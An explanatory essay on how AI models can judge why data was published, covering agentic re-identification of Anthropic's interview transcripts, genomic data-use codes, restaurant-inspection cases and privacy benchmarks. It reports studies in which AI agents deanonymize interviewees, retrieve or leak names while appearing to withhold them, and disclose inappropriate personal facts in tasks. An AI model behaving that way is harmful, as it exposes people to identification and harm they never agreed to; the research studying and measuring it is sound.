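The search could also harm the investor, because someone who sees enough of the agent's web queries could work out which deal the investor is considering. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a benchmark of 1,001 questions that require an agent to use both a company's private files and the web, treats such queries as a possible leak.

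### A private person

Suppose a man asks the assistant for everything it can find about the primary school teacher, and says he has a first date with her on Friday.

Checking that a request fits the purpose of each source does little to protect a private person whose weekly timetable can be pieced together from public pages. The school, the club, the choir and the newspaper all put their pages online for strangers to read, so an assistant could easily conclude that the request fits each purpose. The assistant should instead judge the finished timetable, which could help someone harm her and has little legitimate use. It should refuse to compile the timetable even if she posted most of the pieces herself.

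His stated aim still justifies a smaller request. People who meet online have good reason to check that the other person is real. Even if the assistant doesn't believe him, it can confirm that a woman of that name teaches in the town she mentioned, which takes one or two lookups and reveals little she hasn't already told him.

She may also want to check whether he has a record of violence. The assistant could search court judgments and news reports, and should warn her that a result matching only his name may be about a different man. It can leave out his salary and his parents' address, which won't help her decide whether to meet him.

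## Research interviews re-identified by AI agents

Re-identification starts from a record without a name and finds the person it describes, whereas compiling a profile starts from a name and collects facts. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI. It had removed some identifying details, but within a day a researcher with an off-the-shelf AI agent was working out who some of the interviewees were.

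Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,250 interviewees through crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from a general range of jobs, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. Claude interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic mainly wanted to test its interviewing tool, but it also released the transcripts "for researchers to explore". *The Fabricated Front* (2026), for example, uses all 1,250 to study generative AI and workplace performance. That study depends on what people do with AI at their jobs, not on who they are, so its purpose is close to the statistical purpose of a census table.

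### Putting names to the transcripts

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li (2026) used the scientists' interviews, in which Claude had asked each person to describe a recent research project. She found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in the match. It was very confident about seven interviews, and Li accepted six of those matches after reading the transcripts and papers herself. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A matching paper doesn't always reveal the interviewee, since it may have several authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one.

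Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on the interview transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They judged nine of the names correct and two wrong, the latter because the transcripts contradicted what was known about the people named. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they tried more transcripts, and their success rate was almost the same (27%, compared with Li's 25%). Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also confirmed the identities of six scientists. They can't tell whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither they nor Li disclosed any identities.

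*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews. The first pass gave confident answers for 124, but 60 of those pointed to the dataset itself and not to a person. When an answer named someone, Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times and accepted the match only if the same person came up at least three times. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. An earlier count of 53, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), included cases where the search led only to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

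None of these teams confirmed a match with an interviewee. Repeating a search guards against lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake three times. The number of matches could also grow even if the agents don't improve, because some scientists described work they had not yet published and agents could find it once it is.

Identifying the interviewees could harm them because of what they said. According to Li, some criticised their collaborators or admitted they lacked confidence in their technical skills. Others described uses of AI that may break the rules of a journal or an employer.

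### What Anthropic told the interviewees

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December and suggested that it take down the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual, and that it follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research "where anonymization is expected".

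But according to the script that Li quotes, Claude had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". She doesn't quote a similar promise to the scientists, and all of her matches were scientists, as were those of Lermen and colleagues. The promise applies most directly to the general workers among Wen and Li's 43.

The release therefore supports two accounts of its purpose. On the broad account, Anthropic published raw transcripts for anyone to use. The consent and the licence both support this. *The Fabricated Front* gives the licence as CC-BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse material for any purpose if they credit the source. Li reports that after her complaint, Anthropic reworded the dataset's page to clarify that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. On the narrow account, Anthropic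 published what people think about AI but not who they are. The script supports this, and so does the redaction, since there was little reason to remove names and publication titles if it didn't matter whether readers learned them.

The evidence for the broad account is weaker than it looks. The current version of CC-BY does not grant rights over other people's privacy. The new wording on the dataset's page shows what Anthropic thought after the complaint, so it is poor evidence of what the interviewees understood when they spoke. The full consent process would be the best evidence, but Li says Anthropic had not disclosed it.

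The promise is ambiguous too. Anthropic kept it in the literal sense, because Anthropic itself attributed nothing to anyone. But an office worker who hears it during an interview probably takes it to mean that her manager won't find out what she said. The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard for the scientists to follow when Claude began by asking them to trace a project from "initial idea" to "final output". Li found that Claude's follow-up questions drew out further details, and that some projects could be identified only by combining these details, which is another case of aggregation.

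The two accounts disagree only about whether an assistant may name people. Under either one, it may count themes, compare professions or quote a transcript. But someone who lets strangers read her words has not thereby agreed to let them attach her name, and on naming the assistant should follow the narrow account. Following it mistakenly would leave a user without a name that researchers seldom need, while following the broad account mistakenly could let a scientist's complaints about her supervisor reach the supervisor, which nobody can undo. The interviewees would bear this harm, so what Claude led them to expect should count for more than Anthropic's later explanation.

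Refusing to identify interviewees also hinders people with good motives. One voice actor told Claude that some kinds of voice work had "essentially died". A reporter who wants to speak to this person might ask an assistant to identify them. The assistant should decline and suggest that the reporter ask Anthropic to pass on a message.

Anthropic's terms for later interviews are clearer. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses, consistent with the choices participants make during the session. An assistant given transcripts released on those terms would have a much better idea of what the speakers had agreed to.

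### A test with known identities

Since nobody outside the project knows who the real interviewees are, Wen and Li also created 822 synthetic interviews about people whose identities they knew. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for answering strangers' questions, and gathered details from web pages those people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview around each person's details, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

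Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and web search. The best five each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of these used open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

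These rates are far higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews, probably in large part because these subjects had all publicised themselves online, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the general population. The test is more useful for comparing defences.

For that comparison they used 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one configuration had already identified. This is why average accuracy without any defence was as high as 75.1%. Standard software that masks named entities, such as people and places, reduced it to 62.0%. An instruction not to identify anyone reduced it to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any edit to the text produced. The instruction's effect varied widely between models. Two configurations no longer identified anyone correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly, from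 42.7% to 47.6%.

### Retrieving a name and stating it

The 21.6% figure counts only what the models wrote in their final answers. Wen and Li also checked what the models found while searching. With the privacy instruction, 989 responses withheld the interviewee's name, but in 37% of these the name had appeared in the search results. The instruction also changed how the models searched, cutting the share of all runs that retrieved the name from 76.6% to 43.8%. In 58% of the responses that withheld the name, the model still described the person in some detail, including their occupation, institution or research area, which could be enough for a reader to find them.

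A name can appear in a model's search results without the model connecting it to the interview. But in the main test, models that retrieved the right name identified the person 91% of the time, so in many of these cases the model could probably have given the answer.

If a chatbot's user sees only the final answer, a rule about answers prevents most of the harm to interviewees, because a name that the model retrieves and then withholds does little harm. The rule protects people less well when an AI agent also saves its search results to a file, shows the user its queries or passes its notes to another program. In one of Wen and Li's runs, the model gave an empty answer after sending the person's real name to the search provider in two queries.

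Accuracy scores can also mislead testers by making models that behave differently look equally safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra (at its highest reasoning setting) both scored 0% under the privacy instruction, but Gemini had retrieved the interviewee's name in 62% of its runs and Terra in 18%. Gemini also described the interviewee in nearly every answer that withheld the name, while Terra usually returned an empty answer.

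An assistant should consider why a dataset was published both before it searches and before it answers. If a user asks who gave a research interview, the mismatch between the request and that purpose is clear before any search begins. The assistant still needs to check before answering, because a model can recognise someone from its training data without searching.

An agent may identify people when nobody has asked it to, so checking the user's request isn't enough either. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables of records, one of them anonymised, with one person appearing in both. They then asked ordinary questions, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. These rates are rough because each comes from only 20 cases. An instruction to protect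 privacy cut Claude's average from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

The same instruction lowered Claude's task score much more, from 0.99 to 0.45, when the user named a customer and asked Claude to find that customer's anonymous record. Refusing such a request may not always be right. In one of the examples, the user suspected a customer of posting fake reviews, which a shop has good reason to look into.

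As with the profiles that IcebergExplorer built, a forbidden use can also be made up of steps that each look harmless.

### Re-identification as an audit

The researchers who named Anthropic's interviewees did what the narrow account of the dataset's purpose rules out. But their work was useful because it showed other publishers that this kind of redaction fails, and it helped to produce a better method. Li and colleagues built a tool that finds and rewrites the passages most likely to identify someone, and tested it on the 53 transcripts they had been able to re-identify. Standard masking left 26 to 40 of the 53 people identifiable, depending on which model did the searching. The best versions of the new tool left 0 to 7 identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. They could not have made this comparison without first re-identifying people.

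A stated purpose does little to distinguish an auditor from a stalker, since both ask the assistant for the same thing and a stalker can say he is running an audit. British law combines purpose with conduct. Under the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, it is an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. There are several defences, including one for people who test whether de-identification works. The conditions, in *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), are that the tester:

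- acts with a view to testing the de-identification;
- does not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress;
- reasonably believes that the re-identification is justified in the public interest;
- notifies the Information Commissioner or the responsible organisation without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible.

Li worked in the United States, where this law would not normally apply, but her conduct compares well with its conditions. She contacted Anthropic within a day of the release and published no identities. Wen and Li also notified Anthropic, and an ethics board at ETH Zurich approved the study by Lermen and colleagues. Outsiders can check most of these facts, but they can't check a motive.

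An assistant has to decide whether to help before it knows whether the user will notify anyone, but it can ask how much of the request an audit would need. The useful results of an audit are the share of people who can be identified and the passages that identify them. It needs names only to confirm matches, but that step is important because most of the 124 confident answers in Wen and Li's first pass failed when checked. The publisher is the best party to run the audit, because it can do so before releasing anything and may be able to ask the interviewees. Other researchers can use synthetic interviews or consenting volunteers, as Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*.

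Suppose a university asks an assistant to test whether people can be identified from 200 interviews it has not yet released. The assistant should help, preferably through an account that the university controls, because the test could prevent the harm altogether. A stranger who uploads one transcript from Anthropic's dataset and says he is auditing it has a much weaker case. He would learn almost nothing about how well the redaction works in general by naming one person. The assistant can offer to help him design a test with synthetic interviews instead.

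The person who uploads the transcript might instead say that she is the interviewee and fears her colleagues will recognise her. British law has a defence for people who reasonably believe that the data is about them. The assistant can't confirm her claim, but it doesn't need to, because she already knows her own name and the assistant has no reason to search for it. It can show her which remarks are the most distinctive and help her ask Anthropic to remove the transcript. If she is lying, she learns only which remarks stand out, which she could have worked out by reading the transcript.

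## How a model could work out why data was published

To find out why Anthropic published its interviews, an assistant would have to compare a licence, an interview script and a dataset page that Anthropic reworded after a complaint. Researchers who use genomic data often have an easier time, because many databases label each dataset with a standard code for its permitted uses, and software can check a researcher's plans against the code.

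### Codes for genomic data

The codes belong to the Data Use Ontology, a vocabulary that the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, approved in 2019. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, describe two kinds of term. Permissions cover the broad uses that people agreed to when they gave their data, including:

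- general research;
- health, medical or biomedical research;
- research on a named disease;
- research on population origins or ancestry only.

Modifiers add conditions to a permission, such as not-for-profit use only.

Software can match these terms because they form a hierarchy. A request passes if its code is the same as the dataset's or lies below it in the hierarchy, and if it also meets every modifier. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who wants data for health research and a dataset whose code allows general research. Health research is a kind of general research, so the software approves the request. A request for general research would not match a dataset open only to health research, because the study might have nothing to do with health.

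In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of matching with a human access committee's decisions. They used the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software from the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre. They expressed 118 of 123 use limits and all 52 research proposals in the codes, and the software's decisions then matched the committee's every time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues put the number of requests compared at 51. That is a small test, because even software with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6% would match the committee on 51 requests in a row about one time in twenty. Australian BioCommons' *DAC management* gives a more cautious figure of over 90% agreement in testing.

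The known errors came at the coding stage, where five of the 123 limits did not fit the vocabulary. A larger exercise shows why this happens. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH’s existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, tried to translate 3,575 use limits from a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 93% fitted. Of the 112 that did not fit at all, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, and 40 named a loose group of disorders. The codes rely on a list of diseases, so they can't be used to record a limit such as ageing.

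Agreement with a committee also doesn't prove that the decision was right. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues report that some committees have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding profit-making projects, whoever runs them. A person still has to choose which reading the software will consistently apply.

By February 2021 more than 200,000 datasets had codes, though 203,900 came from a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other organisations had about 2,500 between them. The system has stayed in use since then. AnVIL, an NIH-supported platform for genomic data, has adopted the codes, and CMEO, a newer vocabulary for describing clinical studies, imports them. In August 2025 the Broad Institute's Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) site let researchers request data from several sources with a single application. When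 Rahimzadeh and colleagues wrote, DUOS only suggested a decision, and the committee made it.

Even when a project perfectly matches the code, an assistant needs to know more, because the code covers what the research is for but not who else may receive the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers that they may not share controlled-access data with public generative AI tools. A cancer researcher with an approved cancer project would break the rules by pasting the data into a public chatbot.

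### Could other public data carry codes?

Several European projects aim to extend machine-readable terms to other kinds of data. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a library of reusable templates for Dutch social science data. The templates would be written in the Open Digital Rights Language, a standard way of stating permissions and duties. The UK Data Service is piloting the same language.

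Machine-readable terms may be of limited help. According to *Getting your DUCs in a row*, existing vocabularies are often not descriptive enough, so institutions pick different ones and still can't understand each other's conditions. Finland reduced delays without machine-readable terms. After it created a single permit authority for health and social data, waits for data from several sources fell from as long as fourteen months to a few months on average. Much of the delay seems to come from institutions having different rules, and encoding the rules would not remove those differences.

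Terms also need enforcement. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) describe how the Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites declare their data practices in a form browsers could read, but few adopted it because nothing enforced it. The later Do Not Track signal failed for the same reason. Global Privacy Control, which tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data, has done better because California law backs it and state attorneys general have brought cases.

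A more basic problem is that a code lists permitted uses without giving the reason for them. This matters less for genomic data, where the participants' consent sets the limits. But with other data, software that matched codes would probably have rejected unforeseen uses such as Ben Wellington's study of New York's parking tickets.

### Seven signals of purpose

Without a code, a model has to infer the purpose from other evidence. The table ranks seven signals by how much they reveal about why somebody published the data, not by their legal force. The ranking is a judgement based on cases such as the payroll and the donor records, and nobody has tested it.

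| Signal | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding statute | Aims that a legislature debated before publication | A general open-data law covers thousands of files and gives no reason for any one of them |
| 2. Publisher's own explanation | The reason staff give for this dataset | Staff may confuse collection with publication, or choose a purpose that protects them |
| 3. Fields included and redacted | What the publisher thought readers needed, and which dangers it noticed | A field may be there only because nobody removed it |
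| 4. Dataset documentation | What the figures mean and which comparisons fail | Authors write it for analysts and may never consider the people in the records |
| 5. Licence and terms | Which uses the publisher permits or forbids | A standard licence gives permission without a reason |
| 6. Access barriers | Which recipients or methods worried the publisher | Fees, security rules and old software create barriers too |
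| 7. Customary use | What people have come to expect | A custom may be an abuse that nobody stopped |

A statute is the strongest evidence of why data was published, partly because an agency can't reword it after a bad news story. Its purpose can still be disputed, as when two American judges drew opposite conclusions from the same Senate debate about donor records. Redactions are also strong evidence because they take effort. New York's decision to remove police staff from its payroll file is better evidence of what worried the city than a general statement about respecting privacy.

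A licence can be weak evidence of why data was published, even though breaking it can have legal consequences. One that allows everything reveals almost nothing about the publisher's purpose, but a ban can reveal more. For example, *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model for discovering data access and use* notes that data use agreements commonly forbid researchers to re-identify anyone, which suggests that the provider wanted them to study groups. An assistant should take an express ban seriously wherever it appears.

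Some clauses also change how to interpret a document that doesn't mention a particular use. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to read consent forms for a drug company. The system normally records the answer as unknown when a form does not mention a use, but if the form limits reuse "strictly for the purposes described", it changes every unknown to a no. An assistant that reads a website's terms needs a similar rule, because one sentence near the end can settle every question the rest of the page leaves open.

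Access barriers are weak evidence of why data was published, because publishers put them up for many reasons. NIH (2025) has proposed rules on which data about research participants must sit behind access controls, partly in response to national security directives about foreign access to Americans' data. Such a control is little evidence of what the research was for. The absence of a barrier can be equally weak evidence. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues describe how NIH asked institutions whether summary results from their existing studies were sensitive. If an institution didn't reply in time, NIH made the results open by default.

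### How archivists read a record's origin

Archivists have long had to judge records that arrive with no statement of purpose. *Of Provenance and Privacy* (Bingo, 2011) combines Nissenbaum's contextual integrity with provenance, the archivist's term for where a record came from and how it came to exist. Archivists who use this method ask what roles the writer and recipient had, what activity produced the record, and what that activity was meant to achieve, then infer who expected to read it.

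His main example is the correspondence of Patrick Balfour, Baron Kinross, a travel writer whose friends sent him intimate confessions. Some of the letters came from gay men who were still alive, and possibly not openly gay, when archivists processed the papers. Nobody had marked the letters as confidential, but the writers were confessing to a confidant and plainly expected their letters to stay private.

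Bingo doesn't think this settles whether to open the letters, which could also teach historians about lives that few other sources document. He presumes that records should be accessible and expects the archivist to show why a risk justifies a restriction. He also recommends judging whole series of papers where possible, because reading every letter takes too long. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance how its assistant should treat whole types of records, such as county property files or inspection records.

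The method reveals why someone made a record, which may differ from why someone else published it. It is therefore most useful for explaining individual fields within a record. For example, an assistant that knows how freedom of information requests work can infer why Matt Novak's request included his phone number, even if the website hosting the PDF gives no explanation.

### A procedure for inferring purpose

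The procedure below is reconstructed from the archivists' method and the cases of payrolls, courts, donors and registers. It is not an established method, and nobody has tested it.

1. Identify the publisher and the legal basis for publication. If the data is a copy, look for the original.
2. List the candidate purposes, with evidence and a level of confidence for each. The confidence levels need not add up to 100%, because a publisher can have several purposes at once.
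3. Compare the requested use with each purpose. The use may serve the purpose, have nothing to do with it, or work against it.
4. Weigh the likely harm against the public value, counting only what the assistant's help would add.
5. Help, narrow the help, ask a question, or decline.

The procedure treats purpose only as evidence, so a use isn't wrong just because it fits none of the purposes. Such a use does need more care at the fourth step.

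A question is worth asking only if the answer would change what the assistant produces. For example, the assistant could ask whether the user needs names or only totals, since a user who chooses totals gets something safer whether or not they are honest. Asking why the user wants the data is less useful, because the answer mostly depends on how well the user can make up a reason.

The procedure is worth using when a request singles out people or small groups, or collects records about them in bulk. Most requests don't need it. For example, an assistant can add up overtime by department without investigating why New York publishes its payroll.

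### Two requests about restaurant inspections

Suppose a city's health department publishes every restaurant inspection since 2015. Each record gives the restaurant's name and address, the date, the violations, the score, and the name of the employee who signed for the report. A local law requires publication to help diners choose where to eat. The department's website says publication also encourages owners to keep their kitchens clean. Nothing explains why the records include the employee's name, but inspectors have to give the report to someone, and the name was probably published along with the rest of the record.

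A model might produce this list, with rough levels of confidence:

| Candidate purpose | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help diners choose | The local law | 95% |
| Encourage owners to keep kitchens clean | The department's website | 85% |
| Let residents check the department's work | Inspection dates, which show when visits are overdue | 50% |
| Let people judge individual employees | Only the presence of the name | 5% |

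A pest-control firm asks for every restaurant with a mouse violation in the past six months, so it can offer its services. Finding customers isn't one of the listed purposes. But the firm wants to contact businesses, which publish their own addresses, and the worst likely result is an unwelcome sales call. If some owners accept, fewer restaurants will have mice. The assistant should provide the restaurants and leave out employees' names, which the firm doesn't need.

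A restaurant owner who is hiring a cook has forty applicants and asks which of their names appear on failed inspections. Her wish for a clean kitchen sounds closer to the purpose of the data, but a signature shows only who took the report from the inspector, and that could have been a waiter. An applicant could lose a job because of a violation somebody else caused, or because of somebody else with the same name, and never find out why. The owner gains little from the search, because she can ask applicants about their food hygiene training and call their previous employers. The assistant should decline the search and offer to write interview questions about hygiene.

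An assistant that checked only whether each request was about clean kitchens could have got both wrong by refusing to help the firm and running the owner's search.

### How the inference fails

Sometimes a publisher has several purposes that conflict. The health department might hold back a bad result until the owner has appealed, which is fair to the owner but leaves diners uninformed for a month. Better evidence about the department won't settle which purpose a model should follow, because the dispute, as with French judges' names, is about whose purpose counts.

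Part of a dataset can also stop serving a purpose it was published for. A failed inspection from 2015 doesn't help someone choosing where to eat tonight, but a researcher studying the department still needs it. The assistant should give the diner the latest results and the researcher all of them. People's understanding of an old document can also change. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues warn that committees may gradually start to read a consent form in a way its signers would not have accepted. The Data Use Ontology partly guards against this by permanently fixing the meaning of each code.

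Van der Meer and colleagues say that datasets commonly have no public documentation of their access conditions, which makes decisions about access arbitrary. A model may fill such gaps with guesses. When Amugongo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 488 consent forms, nearly half of its errors were yes-or-no answers to questions that the form did not address. It also found unusual restrictions in only 10 of the 108 forms that contained them. Its accuracy on that question was 71%, lower than the 78% it would have scored by always answering that there were none. A newer model may do better, but developers should let any model answer "unknown" and should test separately whether it notices restrictions.

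A copy of a dataset may not include the terms under which the original was published. A user may upload a spreadsheet called "list_final.csv" with no hint of where it came from, and a data broker has little reason to pass on the conditions attached to the records it sells. If the model recognises the original from the column names, it can apply what it knows about the source. Otherwise, it should judge the request by the kind of information and the likely harm, and should not assume that the data was published without conditions.

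Publishers may also state a purpose in bad faith. Some may choose one narrow enough to block scrutiny, as with the police complaint records. Kochar and colleagues note that companies often define their purposes as broadly as "improving services", which almost any use would fit. A model can compare the stated purpose with what the publisher does and who gains from it. It can also check archived copies of the page, because a purpose that first appeared a week after an embarrassing story deserves little weight.

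Language models are especially prone to inventing rationales, because they can write a plausible purpose for any dataset. The risk grows with the number of purposes a model lists. If it lists five that would each justify a request, and gives each a 20% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5, if they are independent). A model could justify almost any request this way. It would help to require evidence for each purpose, such as a quotation or a redaction, and to have the model list the purposes before it sees the request, so that it can't tailor them to what the user wants.

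### Enforcing the user's purpose

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation for a different problem. An AI agent often reads more than its task requires, then keeps the extra information in notes, summaries and messages to other agents. If a user asks whether she has a meeting reminder, she needs only a yes or no, but the agent may read a notification with a sender, a time, an office address and a phone number.

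Their system turns the user's request into limits on what the agent may keep. A small language model reads only the request and suggests what information the task needs. A conventional program then checks the suggestion and builds a fixed plan, which sets out what the agent may look up, how it may combine the results, and which results it may keep or act on. The plan does not depend on the notification, so nothing in the notification can widen it. In 1,200 test cases, the system protected privacy 99.6% of the time and completed the task 83.3% of the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues caution that the plan may not capture what the user meant, in which case the software will enforce the wrong limits.

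These limits come from the user's purpose, so they can't show whether the user should have the result. If a man asks where a woman who left him now lives, the plan would let the agent keep her address and make it discard everything else. The publisher's purpose and the likely harm bear on whether the agent should search at all. In the restaurant example, an assistant could use both methods together, relying on the inference procedure to decide to help the pest-control firm and then on a plan like this one to keep the employees' names out of the firm's list.

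## What surveys and model tests show about judging data use

To use a publisher's purpose well, an assistant has to predict what the people in a record would object to and act on that prediction while it works. Researchers have surveyed people about which uses of data they object to and built tests of whether models act on such predictions, mostly using the theory of contextual integrity.

### What people think of access to public records

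Kirsten Martin, a business ethics scholar, and Helen Nissenbaum surveyed people about voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership, facts that US public records often hold. They summarise the work in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Respondents rated how appropriate they found a series of short scenarios. The researchers varied the person described, the recipient (such as a bank, an employer or a friend) and the immediate source (the person themselves, the government or a data broker). This let them work out how much each detail affected the ratings.

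Respondents judged every scenario inappropriate when the source was a data broker, even though the same facts were available in public records. They also objected to some ways of obtaining marital status, even though they thought it was easy to find. Those under 35 were more critical of brokers and online government records, compared with asking the person directly.

This is good evidence that people still care about a fact after a government has published it. Martin and Nissenbaum reject the maxim "anything goes" and suggest that agencies could check a user's identity or role, or require users to commit to limited purposes. The EU's ownership registers now do much the same.

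The survey is weaker evidence about what an assistant should refuse. Asking someone directly is polite, but a man with a fraud conviction has a reason to lie about it, and public court records let others check. Ratings of appropriateness may also leave out the benefit to everyone else. Munson, in *Sunlight or sunburn*, surveyed people about putting US campaign donations and property sales online and found a tension between privacy and transparency. It is unclear whether people would see a chatbot that reads out a county record as a way to use the county's website or as another data broker.

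*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 study by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found a different pattern when it asked about private data. The researchers gave 300 ChatGPT users in the United States 30 scenarios each, in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in seven details, including the recipient, its purpose, and whether the user had consented.

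On a 100-point scale, respondents rated sharing as 4.2 points less appropriate when they had not been told about the data collection than when they had been asked for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. All three factors belong to the transmission principle. The recipient and its purpose had no detectable effect. Personalised advertising scored about the same as studying the risks of AI, and an insurance company scored about the same as a university researcher.

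This looks like bad news for anyone who thinks purpose should guide an assistant, but even the effect of consent was tiny. The study also couldn't rule out an effect of purpose nearly as large. For example, the 95% margin of error for fighting terrorism, compared with improving users' experience, runs from about 3.6 points less appropriate to 0.8 points more. Respondents may have skimmed, since each had to read thirty similar paragraphs in a survey that half of them finished within 17 and a half minutes. (The published results also contain mistakes. The p value for anonymity, for instance, doesn't match its t value, although the effect is still significant at the usual 5% level.)

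Respondents mostly disliked the idea of sharing their conversations at all, giving an average rating of 37.6. But their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31.3, so ratings of 10 and 65 were both unremarkable. The details of the scenarios changed ratings by only a few points, so most of the variation must come from differences between people or inconsistency in their answers. An assistant that predicted the average perfectly would still misjudge many individuals.

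### How a contextual integrity test works

A test of a model needs some facts, a task, and an answer key that marks which facts suit the task. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, built one for assistants that remember past conversations. It works as follows:

1. A language model invents ten people and writes about 147 facts about each, covering their finances, health, legal affairs and other parts of life.
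2. The researchers pair each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease.
3. GPT-5 labels each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It does this ten times in each of three roles: someone who distrusts organisations with data, someone who weighs costs and benefits, and someone unconcerned about privacy. A label counts only if all the answers agree.
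4. The model under test receives all the facts and writes a message for the task.
5. Another model checks which facts the message states in full.

The violation score is the share of a person's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where they are inappropriate. The completeness score is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. A test needs both scores because a model that revealed nothing would commit no violations but would be useless.

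| Model | Violations over five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it even once, so the rate can only rise with more tasks and runs, and 25.1% is not the share of messages that leaked something. A model with a 5% chance of revealing a fact on each run would have about a 23% chance of revealing it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.95^5).

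The leaked facts also went to different recipients, so no single landlord or bank would have received them all. The 9.6% is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, since people usually send a letter only once, while the 25.1% mainly shows how inconsistent the model was.

Some of the leaks were glaring, such as a letter to a landlord that mentioned the suspension of the writer's nursing licence and a loan application that described the applicant's weight loss. In other cases GPT-5 chose the right subject but shared too much about it. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones over five runs.

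Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced violations, but only by making it leave out necessary facts too. Letting a Qwen model reason before it answered reduced violations while keeping its answers almost as complete. Some kinds of training can increase violations. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the same test, warns that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may disclose an inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked.

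The answer key may be unreliable because GPT-5 wrote it. But all thirty of GPT-5's own answers revealed facts that it had itself marked as inappropriate, so it could evidently recognise that a fact didn't belong in a letter and still include it. An assistant might similarly describe correctly why a city publishes its payroll, then ignore that purpose when it writes the answer.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises CIMemories because many of its facts make sense only next to other facts, and because much of the released data has blank labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the blanks are probably deliberate, because Mireshghallah and colleagues left a fact unlabelled when GPT-5's answers disagreed. On average, this leaves about 56 of the 147 facts unscored in each task. A judgement about purpose would be most useful in these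 disputed cases.

### Agents that fetch the information themselves

An AI agent can find private information the user never mentioned. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in 11 applications, including email, documents and calendars. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check the manager shouldn't see.

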